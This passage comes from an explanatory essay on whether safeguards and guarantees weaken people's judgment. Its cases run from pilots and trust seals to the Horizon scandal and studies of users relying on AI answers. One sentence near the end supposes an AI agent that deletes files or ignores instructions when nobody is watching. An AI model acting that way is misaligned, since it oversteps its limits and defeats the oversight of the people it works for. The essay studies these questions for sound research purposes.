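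The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival phase, without either of those aids, they left their assigned course in one of 48 cases and their assigned speed in seven. With the autopilot, they never left their assigned course and left their assigned speed four times.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Only one pilot completed the route without a significant error. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging the point where a crew must abandon a landing if it can't continue safely, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

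The part of the experiment closest to judging trustworthiness involved a faulty instrument. Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns of such faults and made the pilot's altimeter give a false reading. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at another altimeter. The five who did not look all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to work out which instrument to believe and act in time. Those who had sometimes practised with puzzling readings in recent training did no better, perhaps because such training usually covers a few familiar faults.

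The study is weaker evidence that automation caused these problems. Nobody had tested the pilots before they spent years with automation, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without it. All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in the older way of navigating, so some loss of skill is likely, but the study can't show how much.

Inattention may also have contributed. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings when their airspeed readings failed (r = .76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they think about something else. But pilots who daydream while the computer navigates may also concentrate less when they have to navigate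 themselves. A sample of 16 pilots is too small to separate the two explanations.

### Whether a second check helps

An obvious remedy is to add a second person. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of failures, both should miss the same failure about 10% of the time.

Skitka tested this with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other also watched for events while working through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If the two students in each pair had watched independently, the pairs' average should have fallen to about 0.6, a difference large enough for an experiment of this size to detect.

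Each student may have relied on the other to watch. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to watch. Both members of a pair also depended on the same aid, so its silence could mislead them both at once.

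Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help either, nor did telling students during training that they must verify each one. Explaining automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that came with no message. The explanation apparently made them more careful only about the messages they received.

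Research on visual search gives a similar result. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

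A second person can still be useful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Organisations can also ask each checker for a separate verdict, which would show who missed what. Skitka's pairs of students gave only joint responses, so there was no record of each student's own judgment.

Technical checks can share weaknesses too. In their last test, Casner and colleagues blocked the system that supplies air pressure to the airspeed instruments, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots checked other instruments, but 15 pilots still came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. A second altimeter had been useful earlier because it didn't share the first one's fault. An organisation that adds a check therefore needs to ask whether the same fault would defeat both checks.

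### Drivers as supervisors

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in a similar position. The car steers and brakes while the driver watches for situations the system can't handle, which become rarer as the system improves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

The effect may depend on the feedback drivers get. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people missed more road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. Across visual search experiments in general, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift in response bias. People apparently learn to expect no target when feedback on nearly every trial confirms that there was none.

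Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for drivers, who seldom learn about hazards they missed. But without that feedback, a driver whose car brakes in time for a cyclist she didn't see may never learn of her mistake, and may credit her own attention for the safe journey.

These experiments tested whether people notice hazards, not whether months of supervising a car make them worse drivers. Bainbridge's concern about later generations of plant operators also applies to drivers. Someone who drove for twenty years before buying a partly automated car has a lot of practice to draw on when they have to take over, but someone who learned to drive in one may have very little.

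## Guarantees given to the public and to organisations

Most of the pilots and plant operators in the previous section had done the work themselves before they supervised a machine. People who rely on public guarantees often have no such experience. Most bank customers, for example, have never examined a bank's loans, so they may have little judgment to lose.

People may also misread the guarantee. Someone who buys a used car that has passed its annual safety inspection might assume that the engine will last, although the inspector mainly checked things like brakes and lights. A friend could correct that mistake in one sentence, but a skill lost through lack of practice would take much longer to restore. In the four cases below, misread guarantees and a lack of motive explain more than lost skill does.

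### Privacy seals and adverse selection

In the late 1990s, companies began paying organisations such as TRUSTe to certify their websites. A certified site could show a seal, often on the page where customers registered or paid. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites to see whether trust seals identified the trustworthy ones. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, and he sat on the company's advisory board. Its software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

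| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from TRUSTe's rival BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. By the formula in the section on monitored behaviour, seeing the seal should have multiplied a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy by 0.45. Treated as a test that accepts some sites and rejects the rest, the seal had a d′ of about −0.26, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

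Complex commercial sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones, and they may also seek certification more often. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms, the association between certification and failing the tests was weaker but still statistically significant.

His explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mostly attracts the people its provider would least like to serve. Suppose applying for a seal costs $8,000 a year. A famous, honest shop would gain only $5,000 in extra sales, because customers already trust it, so it doesn't apply. An unknown, dishonest site would gain $20,000. If the certifier turns away 12% of dishonest applicants, the site's expected gain is $17,600, so it applies. If the certifier turns away 70%, the expected gain falls to $6,000, which is less than the cost of applying. Strict checks therefore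 improve a seal both by catching dishonest applicants and by discouraging others from applying.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. Certifiers earned money for each site they approved and nothing for a rejection (Edelman, 2006). TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided none of them required a member to change anything. A company that charges AI developers for certificates could have the same incentive to be lenient.

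BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, though with so few failures the result could be due to chance. Its approach also proved hard to expand. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also described its standards as rules for consumer privacy based on informed choice. Those rules did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a test address given to it received 485 different emails a week. A visitor who took the seal to mean that signing up would not lead to a lot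 of junk email had misread it, even if TRUSTe had applied its rules perfectly.

In other cases the certifier was wrong. TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although it had promised not to in its privacy policy.

Edelman's study can't show that seals made visitors careless, because he did not observe what they checked before and after they saw a seal. The evidence that visitors relied on seals at all comes from sellers. Hundreds of firms renewed their certificates year after year, and another study found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

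Edelman suggests that some visitors learned slowly from bad experiences, so dubious later members benefited from the reputation of honest early ones. If visitors had learned quickly, they would have ignored the seal, and firms would have stopped paying for it. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. However, he had no ratings from the early years and had to assume that sites had not changed since.

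Visitors also got poor feedback. SiteAdvisor could trace junk mail to its source because it used a new address for each form, but someone who gives every site the same address can't tell which one sold it. Kuwabara's students could at least see reputation scores based on how agents had behaved, whereas visitors could learn little about a site's conduct from a seal based on the site's description of itself.

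### The browser padlock

Since the 1990s, browsers have shown a small padlock when a site uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that outsiders can't read or alter the data. The padlock does not mean that the site's owner is honest. A criminal who copies a bank's login page can encrypt the connection too, and still receives any password a victim enters there.

*An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), a Chromium Blog post by members of Google's Chrome browser team, reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning. When researchers asked people to click on anything that would help them judge an imaginary online shop, many clicked on the padlock. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also displayed it.

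The padlock may once have been a useful clue. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Suppose that half of honest shops had a padlock then, and only 5% of phishing sites did. Seeing one would have multiplied the odds that a shop was honest by ten. If 99% of honest shops and 97% of phishing sites have one today, it multiplies the odds by only 1.02. A shopper who learned to look for the padlock years ago could keep doing so after it had become almost useless, without having lost any of her ability to learn a new rule.

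An older experiment casts doubt on whether people relied much on the padlock. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes how 67 bank customers did ordinary online banking tasks while the researchers removed the signs of a secure connection. None of the customers withheld their password. Since they did not react when the padlock disappeared, they are unlikely to have stopped checking other things because it reassured them, and many people judged websites poorly with or without it.

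Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September of that year, while continuing to warn people about unencrypted connections. The warning is worth keeping because encryption is now normal, which makes a missing-encryption warning more informative than a sign that a connection is encrypted. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, users opened the site's settings more often and did not seem confused. The Chromium Blog does not report whether they also became better at spotting phishing sites. Removing the misleading padlock prevents one mistake, but people still need another way to judge a site, such as checking its address.

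### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance protects bank customers, whereas a customer who misreads the padlock expects protection she doesn't have. In the United States, the government's insurer repays up to $250,000 per customer if a bank fails. A customer with $20,000 in an account therefore gains almost nothing by studying the bank's finances, and it would be odd to call her careless for not doing so.

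Depositor discipline is economists' term for customers withdrawing their money from weak banks or demanding higher interest from them. Researchers study how insurance affects it by comparing insured and uninsured customers of the same banks. Russia provided a natural experiment in 2004, when it began to insure the deposits of households but not those of firms. *Deposit Insurance, Banking Crises, and Market Discipline* (Karas, Pyle and Schoors, 2013) compared how the two groups responded to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. After the change, households became markedly less sensitive to a bank's capital relative to firms. Because firms lived through the same events, general changes in the economy are a less likely explanation.

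Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, used daily records from an American bank heading for failure. Uninsured customers withdrew money after bad news from regulators. New insured deposits largely replaced it, so the bank could still raise money even as informed customers left. This exposed the new customers to little risk but increased the insurer's.

These studies measure whether people act on a bank's weakness, not whether insured people could recognise a weak bank if they had to. *A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) comes closer to measuring this ability because it compares two runs on the same Indian bank, one when the bank was in little danger and one when it was in serious trouble. A customer with good judgment would keep their money in the bank during the first run and withdraw it during the second. The bank's staff and customers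 who had loans from it came closest to this pattern. They were less likely than other depositors to run in the first episode and more likely to run in the second. People who used their accounts often were more likely to run both times. Access to information seems to have mattered a great deal, and most depositors, insured or not, don't have that access.

Uninsured customers may also run for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank's quality. A sound bank with 100 customers who have deposited $1 each might keep $10 in cash and lend out $90. If everyone wants their money today, it must sell the loans in a hurry for 70 cents on the dollar, which brings in $63. The first 73 customers get paid and the other 27 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to run has reason to run too, even if she knows the bank is sound. Insurance removes this reason to panic, and that benefit can easily outweigh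 the loss of some amateur scrutiny. It also saves thousands of customers from separately doing work that a few professional bank examiners can do better.

The insurer itself may be weak. In 1985 the failure of one savings bank in Ohio overwhelmed the private fund that insured it. Customers of other savings banks insured by the fund rushed to withdraw their money, and the governor temporarily closed about 70 of them. Many later qualified for federal insurance and reopened. Within days of the failure, customers had a reason to worry about their banks again, but they had no quick way to find out which ones were unsound.

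### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

When an insured saver stops checking her bank, any loss falls on an insurer that agreed to bear it, but in the British Post Office scandal the losses fell on people who had not agreed to bear them and had little ability to check.

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty computer system.

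The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to prove that the machine was working. That rule was not very demanding, and courts did not routinely examine software expertly under it. In *R v Shepherd*, decided in the early 1990s, the country's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working normally.

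The presumption could also make mistakes hard to notice. Suppose that in one year thieves cause shortfalls in 100 branches and software faults cause them in another 100. If prosecutors assume that the software is right, they will accuse 200 people, half of them innocent. Each conviction would then seem to confirm that Horizon had detected a thief. Its record would look perfect however many faults it had, because each fault would be recorded as a theft.

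A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records she needed. Academics from Probable Futures, a research project, argue that prosecutors and software developers should therefore have to prove that a system is reliable. The civil case that exposed Horizon's faults supports their point. More than 500 subpostmasters sued together and could pay for an expert, who examined Fujitsu's records of known errors. With this evidence, the High Court was able to find in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions.

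According to a 2025 report by DIGIT, a technology news site, the government instead blamed the miscarriages on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a change to the presumption could not prevent. This has some merit, since a party that hides error logs can deceive a court under any rule. But the presumption determines who loses when nobody produces the logs. If the prosecution had been required to show that Horizon worked, missing records would have weakened its case instead of the defendant's, and it would have had a stronger motive to look for them.

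Courts may also have applied the presumption too broadly. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that it properly covers only classes of instruments that courts already accept as generally trustworthy. He writes that nobody intended it to let in every kind of electronic evidence, and that computer scientists don't presume all software is reliable. On his account, courts applied a rule suited to simple devices to a network that handled accounts for thousands of branches. If so, they misjudged what the guarantee covered, as did the shoppers who trusted the padlock.

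None of this shows that Post Office staff lost a skill they once had. The organisation had strong reasons to defend its system, and it still resists similar claims. In March 2026, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program. He said that it had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

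### The state of reform

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. A year later, with no change in sight, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after the minister undertook to address the problem through court rules and guidance to prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported her, complained that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

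The rules have not yet changed much. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to help courts comply with existing laws on hearsay and computer records, a narrower aim than abolishing the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect in October and left the part on hearsay unchanged. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence and planned further study.

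The British committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Almost every trial now includes phone messages, bank records or camera footage, and a hearing about each device would cause long delays for little benefit. But other countries seem to manage with stricter rules. Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system meets formal test protocols.

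Chakrabarti's amendment would have avoided most of the cost by requiring proof only when someone had a reasonable ground for a challenge. This condition is also its weakness, because a court that hears no challenge has no reason to examine the software. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge. To challenge the evidence, defendants would first need to know that the system could be wrong, and the Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having problems with it.

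## How well people judge AI systems, and what reliance does to the skill

People who use an AI assistant can read its answers, and some know enough to notice when one is wrong, whereas shoppers usually can't test what a website's certification seal stands for. If users rarely notice errors, they have little judgment to lose by relying on safeguards, just as people have little skill to lose at telling when a stranger is lying, because they are already bad at it.

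### How people judge a system from cues

Schlicker and colleagues compare judging an AI system to judging someone's personality. Friends infer that a man is outgoing from how much he talks. Users can't observe how a system would behave in every possible case, so they also rely on cues, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an odd answer, a company logo or a colleague's opinion. In this "trustworthiness assessment model", cues connect a system's actual trustworthiness to the trustworthiness a user perceives.

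A user judges an AI system accurately if relevant cues are available and she detects and interprets them correctly. Suppose a doctor is assessing a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its error rate on patients like hers is highly relevant, but unavailable if nobody has measured it. If the maker publishes it behind a link in a settings menu, she may never detect it. If she finds it and takes "90% accurate" to mean the program finds 90% of tumours, she has misinterpreted it. The program's polished screen design is easy to notice but is weak evidence about its errors.

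A safeguard could weaken judgment in three ways, each at a different step. It could hide evidence, so that relevant cues are unavailable. It could reduce people's motivation to look, so that they miss cues. Or it could erode their skill, so that they misinterpret the cues.

Many cues come from other people. For example, a developer reports the accuracy of a tumour-detection program, a certifier uses the report when issuing a label, and a manager buys the program because of the label. If the developer left out how many tumours the program missed, the certifier and the manager may both judge it without that figure. People's standards may also differ, so a program that satisfies the certifier may not be good enough for the doctor who uses it.

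In this model, trustworthiness depends partly on the user, because one sensible standard is whether the system does better than she would. An expert who is right 90% of the time has little reason to defer to a program that is right 85% of the time, but a novice has more reason to. If the expert's accuracy falls to 80% through lack of practice, she should rely on the program too, so relying more after losing skill can be good judgment.

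### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users also have to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, which they can't determine from a published error rate.

A model's confidence in an answer is one cue to whether the answer is right, and developers can often estimate it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the confidence of three language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, with people's confidence in the same answers. People's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers less closely than the models' did and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so some useful evidence was not reaching users.

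Even with that evidence, users would miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence estimates separate models' right answers from their wrong ones. In one set of tests, covering 30 combinations of models and tasks, the estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, between Carla's and Anna's in the first section's invented example.

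The paper also gives an example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce that to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, its developers would have to discard more than half of the correct answers.

### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with wrong answers from a chatbot. In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

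About two thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.62, close to Carla's 0.51, and a c of −1.14, which indicates a strong tendency to accept the assistant's answers.

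The rate for wrong answers overstates how persuasive the assistant was, because some participants would have made the same mistake alone. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25. At these rates, having the assistant improved overall accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

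Participants with the assistant were also more confident, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Since the assistant was wrong about half the time, they probably solved about 51% of the puzzles. They overestimated themselves by about 26 points, compared with about 19 for participants who worked alone. The assisted participants' confidence did not fall reliably when they had received more wrong answers.

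Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. These people may have been more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, without being worse at telling the two apart. If so, the result doesn't conflict, as it appears to, with Carter and Weber's finding that people high in general trust caught more liars. Shaw and Nave also found that participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

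Errors were far more common in the experiment than they would be in a useful assistant. People who search X-ray images for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. If rare errors affect chatbot users the same way, users would reject even fewer wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Better advice and less effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier experiment, tested whether people check advice less when it is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability, which an international test had already measured, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Some recruiters worked alone, and the rest received recommendations from one of three AI systems and knew roughly how accurate theirs was.

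After 12 practice applications, the recruiters averaged roughly the following, according to Dell'Acqua's statistical estimates:

| Help the recruiters had | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 72% |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 19 | 85% | 85% |

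In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using an AI that was 85% accurate spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those using a 75% accurate AI spent about 50% longer. This suggests that the weaker AI made recruiters more careful than usual, a milder reading than Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters with good but imperfect AI "fall asleep at the wheel".

Despite that extra care, the number of correct decisions did not differ reliably between the two groups. The group with the weaker AI did better on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (p of about .05). Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that Dell'Acqua also described the two systems in different words. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well"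 and made "some". The wording could have affected their effort as much as the accuracy did.

Collins also observes that recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. Overruling it lowered their score by about 11 points. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations. These professionals rejected too many correct recommendations, unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, whose mistake was accepting wrong answers too often.

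The table also allows a rough estimate of how well recruiters told the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones, measured as d′. Recruiters with the 85% system appear to have followed about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. The same calculation for the 75% system gives 69% and 5%, a d′ of about 2.1. Such a large improvement with the weaker system is hard to believe. It would mean that recruiters caught 95% of the AI's mistakes, many of which involved borderline candidates, when recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

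### When judging the system requires doing the task

Doing a task and judging a system that does it are separate skills. A manager who reads no Portuguese can't tell by reading an AI translation of a contract whether it contains a mistake. She can still choose a good translation system by comparing test results or by paying a translator to check a sample of each system's work.

Sometimes an answer is much easier to check than to find. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone who can add can see that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together, not the $1.10 the puzzle states. A participant who accepted the 10-cent answer from an assistant could probably have rejected it, but did not check. In other cases, the outcome soon shows which prediction was right. Someone who knows no meteorology can compare two weather apps by noting when it rains.

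A user needs skill at the task when she must judge a single output, can't easily verify it, and has nobody else to ask. Reviewing a scan or complicated code often meets these conditions. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's ability to recognise a failing system depends on how well they do the task without help. But skill is not always enough. An excellent radiologist may not know that a program performs badly on images from one brand of scanner.

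### What happens when experts lose the AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether 19 experienced doctors in Poland had lost skill. The doctors used a camera to examine patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the clinics used it on some days but not others.

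The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The clinics also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which left room for more patients from the clinics' waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which can't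 be ruled out because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that doctors missed.

The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the system arrived. In randomised trials, such systems had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so one might have expected a rate of around 36%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered the rate in examinations with AI.

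Lack of practice is unlikely to have caused the drop. The doctors had worked for almost 28 years on average, and they performed only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. If AI did cause the drop, it more likely did so by making the doctors less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues also think the doctors may have become less motivated and felt less responsible when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using this kind of AI.

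The study measured whether doctors found adenomas, not whether they could tell when the AI had missed one or marked harmless tissue. A less attentive doctor would probably notice fewer of the adenomas the AI missed, but might be just as good at rejecting its false alarms.

### What beginners learn with AI

Relying on AI may keep beginners from gaining a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs using Trio, a set of programming tools new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

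Those who used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the task significantly faster. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, an ability Shen and Tamkin consider crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong. The group without the assistant ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned.

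The results differed greatly with how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
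| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so the table doesn't show that asking questions would help everyone.

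Because the quiz came straight after the task, the experiment can't show how long the gap lasts. The programmers also used the assistant through a chat window, so they had to decide what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do more of the work unprompted.

In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers thought they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. They asked senior colleagues mainly about project conventions, business rules and software design, because AI now answered their coding questions. People can misjudge their own learning, but Shen and Tamkin's participants also reported learning less with AI, and their quiz results were consistent with that.

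*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that, across controlled experiments, AI often improves immediate performance but leaves people's later unaided performance unchanged or lower, depending on how they interact with it. The paper does not claim this proves that AI is eroding learning at scale. It notes that the available data show how people use the skills they have much better than how beginners acquire them.

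Better evidence may become harder to collect. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and then 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A study lasting years would need a comparison group that avoided AI for much longer than 35 minutes.

### From AI help to safeguards

These studies varied or observed the help people got from AI. None added or removed an external safeguard, such as a filter or monitor, and none tested whether people could tell which systems would behave well without one, so they can't show directly that safeguards weaken judgment.

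Safeguards might weaken judgment indirectly. Suppose a filter removes most of the errors from an AI system's code before a programmer sees it. She might then let the system write more of her code, learn less about programming, and become worse at recognising the errors that get through. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that using AI reduces learning, and research that Schlicker and colleagues cite supports the claim that less skilled people miss more failures. The first step, that the filter makes her delegate more, is the least certain. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the better AI more often, and a filter makes an AI system seem better, but the recruiters had also read how accurate their AI was.

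The programmers who used the assistant to find errors or check their code came closest to relying on a safeguard, and they had the lowest quiz scores. The group had only four people, so the result is a reason to run a proper experiment, not evidence of an effect.

The studies also deal more with how competent AI systems are than with how they behave. A programmer who knows the Python library Trio well is more likely to find a bug in AI-written code, but that knowledge helps her much less in judging whether an AI agent would delete files or ignore instructions when nobody is watching.

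### Whether experience improves judgment

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that daily use could make people better at judging a system by teaching them which cues matter, or worse at it as they get used to the system and pay less attention. Experience can also mislead people. They cite research in which people gave more weight to a few personal encounters than to the results of large tests, and more to early errors than to later ones. A user may dismiss a good system because of a mistake on her first day that she would hardly have reacted to after six months.

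Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment learned immediately whether each of their first eight decisions with AI advice was correct. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better. However, their advantage over unaided recruiters was about 3 percentage points in both halves of the main task, so any improvement must have come mostly during this practice. Recruiters followed more accurate systems more often, which is a sign of sensible calibration, but they could have learned to do this from the instructions.

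In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved their performance, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy, so a lack of motivation can't fully explain the problem. Some participants may have been unable to solve the puzzles however hard they tried, and others may not have thought to check an answer that sounded right.

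The clearest improvement came from giving people better evidence. In a second set of experiments, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* matched the explanation accompanying each answer to the model's own confidence. People's confidence then tracked the answers' accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement appeared for all three models, though the evidence was weaker for one. Users improved without long training, so part of their poor judgment had come from explanations that hid the model's uncertainty.

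## Labels, certificates and official testing of AI

Explanations that show a model's uncertainty help someone reading its answer, but not a job applicant who doesn't know that a program sorted her application. Even if she knew, she couldn't inspect the program, compare it with others or refuse to deal with it.

### The case for leaving judgment to experts

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public should not have to judge individual AI systems. They start from a common account of trust, in which a person forms a belief about a system, decides whether to accept the risk, acts, and learns from the result. Members of the public run into problems at every step. They lack the expertise to form a sound belief, there are too many systems to study, and they can't weigh risks they don't understand. They usually have no choice about using a system, because an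 employer or a bank has already chosen it, and they often don't notice it enough to learn from what it does.

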